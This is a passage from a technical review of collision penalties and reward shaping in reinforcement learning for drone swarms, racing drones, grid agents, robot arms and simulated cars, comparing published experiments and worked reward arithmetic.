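| LSTM with attention | 94.8% | 4.7% | 0.5% | 1,806 |

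The learned policies hardly ever froze here, and collisions were their main failure. Adding attention cut collisions by almost half, but successful runs took 84% more steps, so part of the gain came from slowing down. When Diao and Wang removed the obstacles and added more robots, the 2020 policy did best and the plain LSTM stopped working with more than six robots. They compared networks but never trained one with an ordinary distance penalty, so they did not measure the effect of their reward.

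NH-ORCA, which uses no learning, beat every learned policy in this test, but it was given the exact state of every robot and obstacle, while the others had only their laser readings. Han and colleagues found that the learned policy RL-RVO did better than NH-ORCA on physical robots, where position estimates are noisy. With eight robots crossing a circle, RL-RVO succeeded 89% of the time over 50 runs, compared with 68% for NH-ORCA.

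## Quadrotor swarms: a single collision charge and a distance-based cost

Wheeled robots that bump into each other usually stop. Quadrotors, drones with four rotors, keep moving after contact. After a light knock, a quadrotor may be pushed into a third drone, or it may recover and fly on. The reward function therefore has to set the collision penalty for a drone that is still flying.

In *Decentralized Control of Quadrotor Swarms with End-to-end Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Batra, Huang and colleagues (2021) trained groups of eight simulated drones to hold formations, swap places and chase a moving target without hitting one another. The trained policies also worked on small physical drones.

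### What a collision is worth

The main part of each drone's reward per step is

reward = −5 × c − 0.01 × (10 × h + 1 × d)

Here c is again 1 at the step of a collision, d is the distance to the goal in metres, and 0.01 is the step length in seconds. The closeness measure h falls linearly from 1, if two drones were in the same place, to 0 at a set proximity distance. If a drone has several neighbours, their h values are added together. *Collision Avoidance and Navigation for a Quadrotor Swarm* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) extended this reward to rooms with obstacles. Its version also includes terms for stable flight, which penalize hitting the floor, spinning fast, tilting and working the motors hard.

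When a drone is at half the proximity distance from one neighbour, h is 0.5, so the drone loses 0.05 points per step, or 5 points per second. A drone one metre from its goal loses 1 point per second. The penalty for one collision therefore equals the penalty for one second at half the proximity distance, or for five seconds at one metre from the goal.

The training command published with the code sets the proximity distance at twice the collision distance. At each step, a drone about to touch its neighbour loses a hundredth of the collision penalty. A drone that passes quickly, spending 0.2 seconds within the proximity distance with h averaging 0.25, loses only half a point.

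If the proximity distance is 20 centimetres, a drone lingering near a neighbour can back away by one centimetre and reduce its proximity penalty by 0.5 points per second, while increasing its penalty for distance from the goal by at most 0.01 points per second. Drones that share a goal therefore receive a smaller total penalty if they hover just outside one another's proximity zones than if they crowd in.

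By the same arithmetic, a drone that takes a 1% chance of a collision loses 0.05 points on average, as much as it would lose by being 10 centimetres farther from its goal for half a second. The risk is worth taking if it avoids a larger loss. The penalty for a crash is fairly small, although the physical consequences add to it. A drone knocked off course loses another 3 points if it averages one metre from its goal for the next three seconds.

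Discounting changes how the collision charge compares with the distance cost. With a common discount factor of 0.99 per step, the distance cost of staying one metre from the goal forever adds up to only 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1 point. An immediate collision then carries the same penalty as staying five metres away forever, but a collision one second in the future counts for only 1.8 points.

Collisions do not end the episode, so a drone kept from its goal by other drones cannot escape these costs by crashing, as the robot stuck behind an obstacle could.

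### Why the time step multiplies only two terms

The penalties for being close to other drones and far from the goal build up over time, so their weights are set per second and multiplied by the length of each step. This keeps the total the same at any decision rate. If the drones made 200 decisions a second instead of 100, there would be twice as many steps, each with half the penalty.

A collision is a single event, so its penalty is not multiplied by 0.01. That would reduce it from 5 to 0.05, and doubling the decision rate would halve it again. Contact in the simulator can last more than one step, so Huang and colleagues penalize each collision only once. If they penalized every step of contact, a two-step collision would incur a penalty of 10, and using shorter simulator steps would increase the penalty for the same collision.

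The discount factor needs similar care. At 0.99 per step, the horizon is about one second with 100 decisions a second and half a second with 200. Raising the decision rate without adjusting the discount factor therefore makes the drones more short-sighted.

The training command also has a setting that anneals the collision terms over 300 million of the one billion training steps. It presumably raises them gradually, so that the drones can learn to fly before the penalties for collisions become large.

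### Restarting just before past collisions

Huang and colleagues trained eight drones in a simulated room ten metres across, with columns in 20% of the cells that could hold one. Collisions were frequent early on, but each lasted only one or two of the about 1,500 steps in an episode, so the penalty was still sparse.

To remedy this, they trained the policy on the moments before collisions. Whenever a collision happens, the program saves the state of the whole room from 1.5 seconds earlier. Each new episode starts from one of these saved states with a fixed probability (75% in the training command for the 2021 system), and otherwise from a new random arrangement. Once the program has replayed a state more than a set number of times, it drops that state as too difficult for the current policy.

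Without replay, the share of drones that hit something during an episode rose from 5% to 12%, and the share that reached their goal without a collision fell from 95% to 88%. The comparison is fairly clean because the reward and the network stayed the same.

Restarting helps because it makes the penalty more frequent. A full episode with one collision has one penalty in 1,500 steps. After a restart, if the drones repeat their mistake, they receive the penalty within about 150 steps. The algorithm therefore trains on up to ten times as many penalties in the same amount of flying, and that flying includes the decisions that led to the crash.

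Replay makes training visit the dangerous states more often, but it does not change the value of each action in a given state. The penalty is still 5 points, which is equivalent to spending five seconds a metre from the goal. Raising the penalty to 50 would also give collisions more influence on training, but it would make each collision equivalent to fifty seconds at that distance. It would add noise to the updates and might teach the drones to stay away from crowded goals.

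Replay distorts the average, however. In the overtaking example, the simulator produced more accidents but gave each one less weight to compensate. Huang and colleagues describe no such correction, so collisions count for more in training than their real frequency justifies. This wouldn't matter if the network could learn the best action for every state separately. But a small network has to trade off performance between states, and replay shifts that tradeoff in favor of dangerous states, which is probably what a designer wants.

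Replay also suits a swarm in which every drone is learning. The program saves the state of the room but lets the drones choose their actions afresh, so each drone responds to its neighbours' current behaviour rather than the behaviour that caused the original crash. Some collisions are already unavoidable 1.5 seconds ahead, and practising them would teach the drones little, but the rule for dropping states is crude and may also discard some that are merely hard.

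Prioritized level replay, an established method that chooses starting situations by the size of the critic's errors, had a success rate about 5% lower than Huang and colleagues' method. They suggest that this is because it splits training between reaching the goal quickly and avoiding collisions, while their method focuses on collisions.

They also compared the full system with two others, SBC and GLAS, in the same kind of room. SBC corrects each drone's acceleration to keep it safe and involves no learning. GLAS learns by imitating a central planner.

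| Method | Success | Collision | Computing time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBC | 99% | 1% | 21 ms |
| Huang and colleagues | 97% | 3% | 5 ms |
| GLAS | 75% | 25% | 15 ms |

SBC was slightly safer here. But when the researchers enlarged the columns until the narrowest gaps were 15 centimetres wide, for drones 10 centimetres across, SBC failed and the learned policy still worked.

For physical drones, Huang and colleagues trained a much smaller network with 1,820 parameters. In simulation, it had a collision rate of 4% and a success rate of 88%. The remaining 8% of drones avoided every collision but never reached their goal.

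### How one collision sets off others

Eight drones form 28 pairs that could collide, and 128 drones, the largest swarm that Batra and colleagues tested, form 8,128. A collision can also cause others, because a drone that has been hit may tumble into its neighbours, and drones that dodge it may hit others.

Suppose each collision causes m more on average. One initial collision then leads to a total of

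1 + m + m² + … = 1/(1 − m)

collisions. That is 1.1 if m is 0.1, 2 if m is 0.5 and 10 if m is 0.9. In a denser swarm, a tumbling drone has more neighbours within reach, so m is higher. The number of collisions can therefore rise steeply even if the policy makes no more initial mistakes than before.

Density probably matters more than the number of drones. Huang and colleagues increased their swarm from 8 to 32 drones in the same room without a significant drop in the success rate. The racing drones of Geles and colleagues all have to fly through the same gates, which are 1.5 metres wide. When copies of one policy raced each other, they completed about 90% of the race on average with four drones, but 56% with eight.

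Chains of collisions also weaken the link between the penalty and the mistake. With a penalty of 5 for each drone involved in each collision, the swarm loses 100 points in total from a chain of ten two-drone collisions, but the drone that started it may lose only 5.

### Individual and shared penalties

Giving every drone the same team penalty can make each one account for the whole chain. *Latent Semantic State Estimation for Reliable Swarming of UAVs under Intermittent Connectivity* (2026) does this for drones that explore an area together. At each step, the program counts the pairs of drones that are closer than a safe distance and subtracts the weighted total from their shared reward. *Cooperative Multi-UAV Navigation in Complex Environments via Systematic Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* combines both kinds of penalty. Its formula, as printed, adds up all the drones' individual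 rewards, so each drone would also be penalized for its teammates' collisions.

A shared penalty makes it hard to detect the effect of one drone's behaviour. In a swarm of N drones, each drone belongs to N − 1 of the N(N − 1)/2 pairs, a fraction 2/N of the total. If all pairs are equally likely to collide, and do so independently, the variance of the shared penalty is N/2 times the variance of the part that involves a given drone. Detecting the same improvement therefore takes about N/2 times as many episodes as it would with a penalty for that drone's collisions alone.

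| Drones | Pairs | Pairs that include a given drone | Episodes needed, compared with an individual penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 28 | 7 | 4 times as many |
| 32 | 496 | 31 | 16 times as many |
| 128 | 8,128 | 127 | 64 times as many |

Ourari, Cui and colleagues (2021), in *Nearest-Neighbor-based Collision Avoidance for Quadrotors via Reinforcement Learning*, chose individual penalties for this reason. They call their reward selfish because it depends only on each drone's own goal and collisions, and argue that a shared reward becomes noisier as the swarm grows. Each drone gains points for flying toward its goal and loses 1 point per step for every other drone within 7 metres. They counted a collision only when drones were less than 1.5 metres apart, so the penalty also serves as a warning, but it doesn't grow as another drone gets closer.

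Even with individual penalties, a drone loses reward for collisions that another drone caused. Ourari and colleagues believe this made their drones keep extra distance, even when they were far from the 7-metre limit. When five drones swapped places across a circle, the closest approach averaged 12.4 metres. Momentum may explain part of this margin. The simulated drones took about a second to respond to a change of speed, and at their top speed of 30 metres per second they could cross 7 metres in less than a quarter of a second. With 50 drones the margin almost vanished, and the closest approach averaged 1.67 metres.

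Selfish penalties also ignore the harm a drone causes to others. If drone A swerves and B hits C while dodging it, A goes unpenalized, just like drone D on the far side of the room.

| Penalty | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Shared | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Difference reward | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

A difference reward compares the team's result with the result it would have had without a given drone. Removing A, B or C alone would have prevented the collision, so each is penalized the full 10 points, while D receives no penalty. *Modular Reinforcement Learning For Cooperative Swarms* (2026) points out that self-interested collision rewards are generally not aligned with the swarm's goal, while their difference-reward versions are guaranteed to be. In its item-collecting task, the rewards weigh the time robots lose resolving a collision against the productive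 time that follows. However, a learner has to estimate what would have happened without each drone, which is difficult.

There is little direct evidence on collisions. Li and Li (2026), in *Scaling up Energy-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Mission-Oriented Drone Networks*, compared individual and shared rewards for drones that divide inspection jobs among themselves, but assumed that the drones avoid collisions automatically. With ten drones on a 5 × 5 grid, nearly every mission succeeded under either reward. As the grid grew to 8 × 8 and the team to 26 drones, the success rate dropped sharply under the shared reward but stayed close to 100% under individual rewards. This supports the argument about noise, but the result concerns finishing jobs, which gives a drone useful feedback far more often than collisions would.

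Huang, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *A Learning Framework For Cooperative Collision Avoidance of UAV Swarms*, trained up to ten drones with individual rewards and no special method for assigning credit. Their system beat several methods designed for teams when there were more than three drones and at least two obstacles. But its reward included a term for following smooth contours around obstacles, and the researchers trained the other methods without it. They attribute the improvement to this term, so the experiment doesn't show that individual rewards are better than shared ones.

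Individual penalties seem like the better starting point for a large swarm, because a drone learns little from a shared penalty when it cannot detect its own effect on that penalty. The case for them is weaker in a dense swarm, where much of the damage a drone causes is to drones it never touches.

### Racing drones: when the lost race is the larger penalty

Geles and colleagues also penalize drones individually, but in their work most of the loss from a collision comes from ending the race. A drone that hits an opponent loses 1 point plus 0.01 times its speed in metres per second, or 1.15 points at 15 metres per second, roughly the average speed in a race. At that speed and 50 decisions a second, a drone earns about 0.3 points per step for progress. With the discount factor of 0.985, the rest of a long race is worth about 0.3/0.015 = 20 points, so ending the race accounts for about 95% of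 the total loss.

A random 10% of these collisions do not end the race, so that the policy can practise recovering. This exception therefore reduces the average reward lost per collision by nearly a tenth, if the drone can fly on at full speed.

Speed has little effect on the penalty for collisions between drones. Going from 10 to 20 metres per second raises it only from 1.1 to 1.2. The penalty for crashing into a wall also rises with speed, but without the factor of 0.01, so hitting a wall appears to carry a far larger penalty than hitting an opponent at the same speed. For a gate, the extra penalty grows with the square of the distance by which the drone missed the opening.

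Just before contact, the proximity penalty per step is about as large as the fixed penalty for a collision, compared with a hundredth of that penalty in the swarm of Batra and colleagues.

Geles and colleagues varied the coefficient of 0.01 and found that the drones flew faster but less safely as it decreased. At 0.01, groups of four completed over 89% of the race. The same coefficient scales both the proximity penalty and the collision penalty, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. In the formula as printed, it multiplies only the part of the proximity penalty that depends on speed, so setting it to zero would reduce that penalty by only a sixth at 20 metres per second.

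At the start of training, opponents are invisible and cannot be hit, so that the policy learns to race before it learns to avoid other drones. Later, it trains against earlier versions of itself three-quarters of the time and against a fixed pool of 20 other policies the rest of the time, some of which ignore their opponents. Geles and colleagues call this league-play.

In 64,000 simulated four-drone races, policies trained alone had the fastest average lap, at 4.93 seconds, but failed to finish most of their races. League-play policies averaged 4.96 seconds and had the highest completion rate. In races between copies of the same policy, averaged over all group sizes up to eight, the crash rate was 23% for league-play policies and 78% for policies trained alone. Those trained alone had never seen an opponent, so this gap shows the value of training with others rather than the value of any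 particular reward term.

Most crashes were still collisions with opponents, whatever the training method. Geles and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of avoiding others whose behaviour changes. The penalty for hitting an opponent was also lower than for hitting a wall, which may contribute, but they did not test that.

The results carried over to real drones. League-play policies completed every race with two or three autonomous drones and an average of 91% of the distance with four. In five races against a Swiss champion, the autonomous drone always finished, while the human pilot completed an average of 53% of the distance. Trailing pilots take more risks, and most of the champion's failures were crashes into gates or losses of control.

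Another experiment changed what the drones observe rather than how they are rewarded. The standard network uses an attention module that handles any number of opponents in any order. When the researchers replaced it with a fixed list of opponents, the drones hit gates more often than they hit each other, so poor information about opponents had disrupted their flying in general.

The other experiment concerned downwash, the turbulent air beneath a drone. Two drones flew in circles, one half a metre above the other. With policies trained without simulated downwash, the lower drone drifted in height or fell behind when it followed the upper one. With policies trained with downwash, it sped up, overtook the upper drone and stayed out of its wake. No term in the reward penalized flying through the wake, but the drones learned to avoid it because the turbulence disturbed their flight and so lowered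 their reward.

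## Experiments that remove the penalty or the shaping

The drone-racing experiments could not separate the effects of the collision penalty and the proximity penalty. A clean test would train the same group of agents four times, with both penalties, with each one alone, and with neither, and change nothing else. None of the four closest experiments does this. Three train a single agent, and the fourth trains several agents but has no collision penalty in its reward.

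### Delayed rewards for agents on a grid

*ARMS* (Abboud and Gal, 2026) trained 8, 16 or 32 agents to navigate a 20 × 20 grid with 30% of its cells blocked. At each step, an agent stays in place or moves to a neighbouring cell, and it receives a new goal whenever it reaches its current one. It sees the 11 × 11 cells around it, including any other agents and a planned route to its goal.

An agent earns 0.01 points each time it steps onto a cell of its route, and collisions carry no penalty. Abboud and Gal made this reward sparse by withholding it and giving the agent the total every 20 steps. The delayed reward is sparse in a different way from a rare collision penalty. The agent cannot tell which of its last 20 moves earned the points, but it receives reward a dozen times in a 256-step episode, whereas a collision penalty may be missing from a whole batch of episodes.

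One experiment compared three rewards: the delayed reward alone, the delayed reward plus potential-based shaping, and a learned reward that replaces the delayed one. The potential was based on the distance to the goal. All three conditions used the same training map, learning algorithm and amount of practice (about four million actions), and each had ten training runs.

The learned reward comes from ranking. The program takes pairs of 16-step stretches from recent episodes and checks, for each agent, which stretch earned more of the original reward. A separate network assigns a reward to every combination of observation and action. If its rewards add up to R₁ over one stretch and R₂ over the other, the estimated probability that the first stretch is the better one is

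e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

If the assigned rewards sum to 0.3 over the first stretch and 0.1 over the second, the estimated probability that the first stretch earned more is 55%. If it did earn more, training pushes this probability toward 100% by raising the rewards along the first stretch and lowering them along the second. Over many pairs, moves that occur mostly in the better stretches end up with higher rewards, so the agents get feedback at every step. The agents then train with the new rewards, which produces new stretches to rank.

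The table shows how much of the original reward the agents had collected by the end of training, when each agent's critic used only that agent's observations.

| Agents | Delayed reward only | Potential-based shaping | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1,115 | 1,414 | 2,117 |
| 16 | 1,213 | 1,307 | 2,156 |
| 32 | 1,023 | 1,077 | 2,072 |

With 16 agents, the learned reward's advantage over the delayed reward grew from 39% when the delayed reward arrived every 10 steps to 136% when it arrived every 30. The learned reward had no advantage when there was no delay.

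These totals overstate what the agents learned. They appear to come from runs with little exploration, in which eight agents trained on the learned reward reached a total of only about half a goal per episode. Abboud and Gal explain that agents could collect points by stepping back and forth along their routes, much as the simulated bicycle did by riding in circles. With more exploration, eight agents reached about nine goals per episode, and 32 agents reached 30, up from three. The paper gives no such figures for the other two rewards, so it is unclear how much the learned reward helped agents reach their goals.

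Abboud and Gal measured collisions in the runs with more exploration, on 50 maps that the agents had not seen. The figures are collisions per step for the whole group.

| Agents | Delayed reward only | Potential-based shaping | Learned reward | Reduction from learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.37 | 1.36 | 1.08 | 21% |
| 16 | 2.88 | 2.96 | 1.96 | 32% |
| 32 | 7.77 | 6.62 | 4.27 | 45% |

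Collisions per agent per step rise from 0.17 with 8 agents to 0.24 with 32 under the delayed reward, while they stay at about 0.13 under the learned reward.

Collisions probably fell because an agent that bumps into another makes no progress, so stretches with many collisions tend to rank lower. In one example from the paper, the learned reward turned negative as an agent passed right beside others. The network had in effect learned a proximity penalty without any explicit signal that collisions were bad. Even so, 32 agents had more than a thousand collisions per episode.

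Potential-based shaping also gave feedback at every step, but it barely reduced collisions. Its potential measured distance as if the grid had no walls, which may have made it a poor choice. An agent taking the correct route around a wall often has to move away from its goal by that measure, and it loses reward for doing so. A potential based on the length of the actual route might have worked better.

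### What potential-based shaping guarantees with several learners

Potential-based shaping does not change a single learner's best policy. Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, extended the earlier proofs to several learners and showed that shaping does not change their set of Nash equilibria.

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) explains that the shaping shifts an agent's return by the same constant whatever policies the agents follow. An agent that could not gain by changing its policy therefore still cannot once the shaping is added.

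The agents may still end up in a different equilibrium. Suppose two robots meet in a corridor. In the first step, each moves to its own right or left, and in the second they drive on. If both move right, they pass and earn 10 points each. If both move left, they also pass but earn only 6 each, because each then needs a detour to its next stop. If one moves right and the other left, they collide and lose 10 each. Both ways of passing are equilibria, because a robot that switches alone causes a collision.

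Now the designer gives each robot a potential of 4 while it is on its right and 0 otherwise, including at the end. A robot that chooses right gains 4 points in the first step and loses them in the second. Ignoring discounting, the totals are still 10, 6 and −10, so both equilibria remain. But robots that have not yet learned what happens in the second step respond only to the immediate 4 points. Both try right, pass each other and keep choosing right.

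If the designer had put the potential on the left, the same process would have led the robots to the equilibrium worth 6, and neither robot could have improved on it alone. *SAT-MARL* (2020) also notes that potential-based shaping can improve or worsen performance, depending on the potential and the task.

The potential can change during training, a case Devlin and Kudenko (2012) address in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*. *An Empirical Study of Potential-Based Reward Shaping and Advice* tested a potential that encouraged simulated football players to keep a minimum distance from their teammates. As with a single learner, such shaping adds no lasting reason to keep that distance.

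The guarantee holds only if the shaping uses the same discount factor as the learners and the potential depends only on the situation, not on the other agents' actions. *SAT-MARL* used a discount factor of 1 for the shaping and mostly 0.95 for learning, but reported that the mismatch had little practical effect.

Rewarding one agent for another's success can change a game's equilibria. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* illustrates this with the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting, although both would be better off if both cooperated. If each player receives the sum of both rewards, mutual cooperation becomes the only equilibrium. A team-wide collision penalty can have a similar effect.

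Abboud and Gal prove a related result for learned rewards. The equilibria stay the same if, for each agent and any fixed behaviour of the others, the learned reward ranks every possible trajectory in the same order as the original reward. The proof assumes that nothing happens by chance, but their agents choose actions partly at random, and a network trained on samples will not rank every trajectory correctly. A learned reward that matched the original ranking exactly would also preserve any flaw in the original reward, such as giving points for stepping back and forth.

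### When crashing ends a losing episode

In preliminary runs with the robot arm that reaches past two pillars, Hao ended the episode whenever the arm hit a pillar. Without the proximity term, the arm's collision rate during training rose to 100%. Hao therefore let episodes continue after contact in the main experiments. The paper does not explain this rise or report whether it also happened with the proximity term.

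The reward may be one cause, because an untrained arm loses far fewer points by crashing early than by wandering. At every step, the arm loses 0.05 points plus one point per metre of distance from the goal. An arm that wanders about 0.4 metres from the goal therefore loses 0.45 points per step, or about 28.5 over a full episode of 100 steps with a discount factor of 0.99. If it hits a pillar after five steps and the episode ends, it loses only about 2.4, assuming the collision penalty of 0.2 from the main experiments.

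Reaching the goal is better still, because it earns 5 points. In the main experiments, arms trained without the proximity term had an average return of 3.27. But an algorithm that learns to crash first may keep crashing and never learn to reach the goal.

Another possible cause is the layout. The straight line to every goal crosses at least one pillar, so an arm that heads directly for its goal hits one, and the episode ends before the arm can receive the reward for arriving. The preliminary runs do not distinguish between the two explanations.

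More generally, an agent that has a terminal collision loses

P + V

where P is the collision penalty and V is the return the agent would have received by continuing. V acts as an implicit penalty if it is positive and as a reward for crashing if it is negative. In the following table, the car's average reward is an assumption, and its discount factor is also 0.99.

| Agent | P | V | Total loss from crashing |
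|---|---|---|---|
| Arm that wanders | 0.2 | −28.5 | −28.3 (a gain) |
| Arm that reaches its goal | 0.2 | 3.3 | 3.5 |
| Car that earns 0.5 per step | 0 | 50 | 50 |

The same penalty can be far too small early in training and unnecessary later, because V rises as the agent improves. Adding 0.5 points to every step would make the arm's rewards positive. But reaching the goal also ends the episode, so the arm could earn about 27 points by hovering just short of the goal instead of 5 for reaching it.

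Hao's main experiments avoid this problem and compare 30 arms trained with the proximity term to 30 trained without it. The collision penalty, the training time and the rest of the task stayed the same. The arms trained without the proximity term also had no penalty for rising above the pillars, but removing the proximity term alone gave similar results.

With pillars of the size used in training, 94.3% of attempts with the term and 92.5% without it reached the goal safely, a difference that could easily be chance. The term had a clearer effect on learning speed. With it, half the arms had stopped colliding for good by the first check, at 15,000 steps. Without it, the median arm took 127,500 steps to stop, and nine of the 30 were still colliding when training ended at 150,000.

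Arms with the proximity penalty also reached the goal less often, in 93.5% of attempts at the end of training, compared with 99.0% for arms without it. When Hao doubled the penalty's weight, three of ten arms never learned to reach the goal. Of the four experiments, this is the cleanest test of removing a proximity penalty, but it covers only one agent with a mild collision penalty.

### Driving with the penalty set to zero

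Huang, Sheng and colleagues (2026) removed the explicit collision penalty in *DriveVLM-RL*. They trained one car in a simulated town with 20 other cars, 20 pedestrians, 20 motorcycles and 20 bicycles.

The reward at each step is the product of four scores between 0 and 1, for driving near a target speed, staying in the middle of the lane, pointing along the road and not swaying. Models that relate images to text set the target speed. One model compares an overhead view of the traffic with descriptions of a clear road and of a crash. When the front camera shows a pedestrian or cyclist, another model describes the danger, and this description can lower the target speed further. The car can therefore lose reward for driving too fast toward a pedestrian well before it hits anyone. The models are needed only during training.

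In the version without a penalty, hitting another vehicle still ended the episode but didn't reduce the reward. Hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist did neither. The researchers retrained two other methods in the same way: VLM-RL, an earlier system with fixed descriptions, and ChatScene-PPO, which rewards smooth driving. They trained each method three times and tested each run on the same ten routes.

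| Method | Success with penalty | Success without | Collisions per drive with penalty | Collisions per drive without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveVLM-RL | 57% | 50% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| VLM-RL | 40% | 40% | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| ChatScene-PPO | 40% | 47% | 0.60 | 0.53 |

Each percentage is based on 30 drives, so the drop from 57% to 50% is only two drives. Removing the penalty had no clear effect on any of the three methods, including the one that crashed in more than half its drives with or without it.

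The implicit penalty helps explain why DriveVLM-RL could do without an explicit one. Its rewards are never negative, so a car that hits another vehicle loses all the reward it would have received afterwards. The arm's rewards were negative at almost every step, so ending the episode could spare it further negative rewards. The two results are therefore compatible, even though the car had no explicit penalty and the arm probably did.

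Ending the episode after a collision does not guarantee careful driving, however. ChatScene-PPO's training episodes also ended when its car hit another vehicle, but the car still did so in 81% of the last 100 episodes, compared with 23% for DriveVLM-RL.

Collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists are a better test of the shaping because they had neither an explicit penalty nor the implicit one. DriveVLM-RL's car hit at least one of them in 27% of its last 100 training episodes, compared with 34% for VLM-RL and 33% for ChatScene-PPO. Huang and colleagues take this as evidence that the shaping alone teaches the car to anticipate danger. The advantage is modest given only three training runs per method, and hitting someone in 27% of episodes is still unsafe.

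The opposite case is a method called TIRL-SAC, which subtracts 1 point for a collision and gives no other reward. Its car averaged 0.45 kilometres per hour on the test routes, covered about 1.5 metres per drive and never reached a destination. Standing still earns zero, which is the highest return this reward allows. The simulator ends an episode if the car is stuck for 90 seconds, but this doesn't discourage standing still because ending early forfeits no reward.

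A dense signal can have the same effect if it only penalizes danger. Another method, LORD, penalizes the car at every step based on how closely its situation resembles a dangerous scene. The car covered about 4 metres per drive and also completed no routes.

### Parking with a graded collision penalty

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *REAP*, trained one car to park using its cameras, first in simulation and then on a real vehicle. A fixed penalty is the same for every collision, so they replaced it with one that depends on how much of the car's planned path over the next half second would be in collision. If 80% of the path overlaps an obstacle, the penalty is four times as large as if 20% does. The car can therefore learn that one bad move is better than another, even if both end in contact.

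They added a second term to encourage a margin. Each position has a clearance score, the square root of the distance to the nearest obstacle in metres, capped at 1. The term is

lowest score during the move − score at the start

If the car moves from 25 centimetres away to 9, its score falls by 0.2, from 0.5 to 0.3. Moving from 1 metre away to 81 centimetres covers slightly more distance but lowers the score by only 0.1.

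The starting position counts as part of the move, so the term can never be positive. A car that backs away does not recover the points it lost, as it would with potential-based shaping, and it loses another 0.2 points if it approaches again. A car that waits 9 centimetres from a wall loses nothing, whereas an ordinary proximity penalty would penalize it at every step. This is useful in parking because a properly parked car may have to stand close to an obstacle. The narrowest spaces in the study left about 10 centimetres on each side.

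Li and colleagues removed one part of the reward at a time and tested each version on ordinary parking spaces. The anchor reward in the last row is a one-time bonus for reaching a position from which a conventional planner can finish parking.

| Version | Success | Collision | Timeout | Out of bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 83.5% | 11.5% | 5.0% | 0.0% |
| No predictive penalty | 77.0% | 15.0% | 6.0% | 2.0% |
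| No margin term | 73.5% | 16.5% | 7.0% | 3.0% |
| No anchor reward | 76.5% | 20.0% | 3.5% | 0.0% |

Assuming each version made 200 attempts, as in the paper's main comparison, removing the predictive penalty raised collisions from 23 to 30, and removing the margin term raised them to 33. These differences could be due to chance. Removing the margin term also reduced successful attempts from 167 to 147, which is stronger evidence of an effect, though the paper does not show how much results vary between training runs.

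Li and colleagues do not say whether they restored a fixed penalty when they removed the predictive one. The experiment therefore shows that the full reward had the best results, but not that a graded penalty works better than a fixed one.

Removing the anchor reward increased collisions more than removing either safety term did, even though the anchor reward does not involve obstacles. One possible reason is that, without this reward, a car spends more time manoeuvring from awkward positions and so has more chances to hit something.

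## What a driving reward says a crash is worth

A designer can find some faults in a reward function before training by adding up the rewards for a few imagined drives. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) proposed eight checks for such faults in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* and applied them to 19 published papers. Two of the checks concern how heavily the reward function penalizes a crash. Each of the ten papers they examined most closely is about training a single car.

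### Is a crash worse than staying parked?

The first check compares the returns for three cases: the car reaches its destination, drives well until it crashes halfway, or never leaves its parking spot. Almost anyone would rank reaching the destination first, staying parked second and crashing last, so the returns should follow the same order.

Knox and colleagues could estimate these returns for nine of the ten papers (in the tenth, collisions were impossible). In seven of the nine, crashing halfway returned more than staying parked. One of the seven, which was for a racing video game, had no collision penalty.

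The table shows three of the rewards that failed and the two that passed. The three failures are the reward published with the driving simulator CARLA in 2017, the reward for a 2018 system called CIRL, and a 2020 reward for a policy that picks manoeuvres for a motion planner. The two that passed are a 2018 reward for crossing intersections with a blocked view and a 2019 reward for LeTS-Drive, which drives through crowds. The returns are undiscounted because Knox and colleagues regard discounting as an aid to training rather than part of the task. They assumed most of the route lengths and speeds.

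| Reward | Route | Crash halfway | Parked | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA | 1 km | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| CIRL | 1 km at 60 km/h | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Manoeuvre policy | 1 km at 60 km/h | 175 | −3,711 | 550 |
| Intersection | 20 m in 4 s | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| LeTS-Drive | 40 m in 29.6 s | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |

For the crash, LeTS-Drive prints −516, which seems to leave out the car's speed. The formula gives −2,342, and only that figure produces the paper's final result.

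### The crash rate at which driving breaks even

A reward can pass the first check and still make crashes far too cheap. The second check finds the crash rate at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return. Knox and colleagues illustrate it with a 1 km route on which a crash returns −10, staying parked −5 and success 10. If p is the probability of success, the two options are equal when

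10p − 10(1 − p) = −5

which gives p = 0.25. The car then completes one trip for every three crashes, or a third of a kilometre of successful driving per crash. Adding the half kilometre before the crash itself gives 0.83 km per crash. Any policy that drives farther than that between crashes has a higher expected return than staying parked.

The same calculation gives 0.11 km for the intersection reward and 1.02 km for LeTS-Drive. For comparison, Knox and colleagues used human crash rates from the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Rates of Motor Vehicle Crashes, Injuries, and Deaths* (2017), which covers police-reported crashes in the United States in 2014 and 2015. They roughly estimated the crash rate for drunk teenagers by multiplying the rate at ages 16–17 by 37.

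| Reward or driver | Kilometres per crash |
|---|---|
| Intersection reward | 0.11 |
| LeTS-Drive reward | 1.02 |
| Drunk driver aged 16–17 | about 3,000 |
| Driver aged 16–17 | 112,000 |
| Driver aged 50–59 | 511,000 |
| Driver aged 60–69 | 668,000 |

Police reports miss many light bumps that a simulator would count, but that can hardly account for a gap this large.

The result for LeTS-Drive also depends on how long the parked car waits. The car loses 1 point per second, and Knox and colleagues ended the wait at the simulator's limit of 120 seconds. If the wait had lasted 39 minutes, staying parked would have lost as many points as the crash, and the reward would have failed the first check too.

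### How shaping makes crashes cheap

Suppose a car earns g points per kilometre, loses P points in a crash and gets nothing for staying parked. Driving breaks even when the car covers P/g kilometres per crash. The CARLA reward gives 1 point per metre. In the crash that Knox and colleagues assumed, the car loses 2 points for leaving its lane and 0.00002 for being wrecked, so the crash cancels about two metres of progress. At 1 point per metre, the penalty would have to be 112 million points for driving to break even at the crash rate of a 16-year-old.

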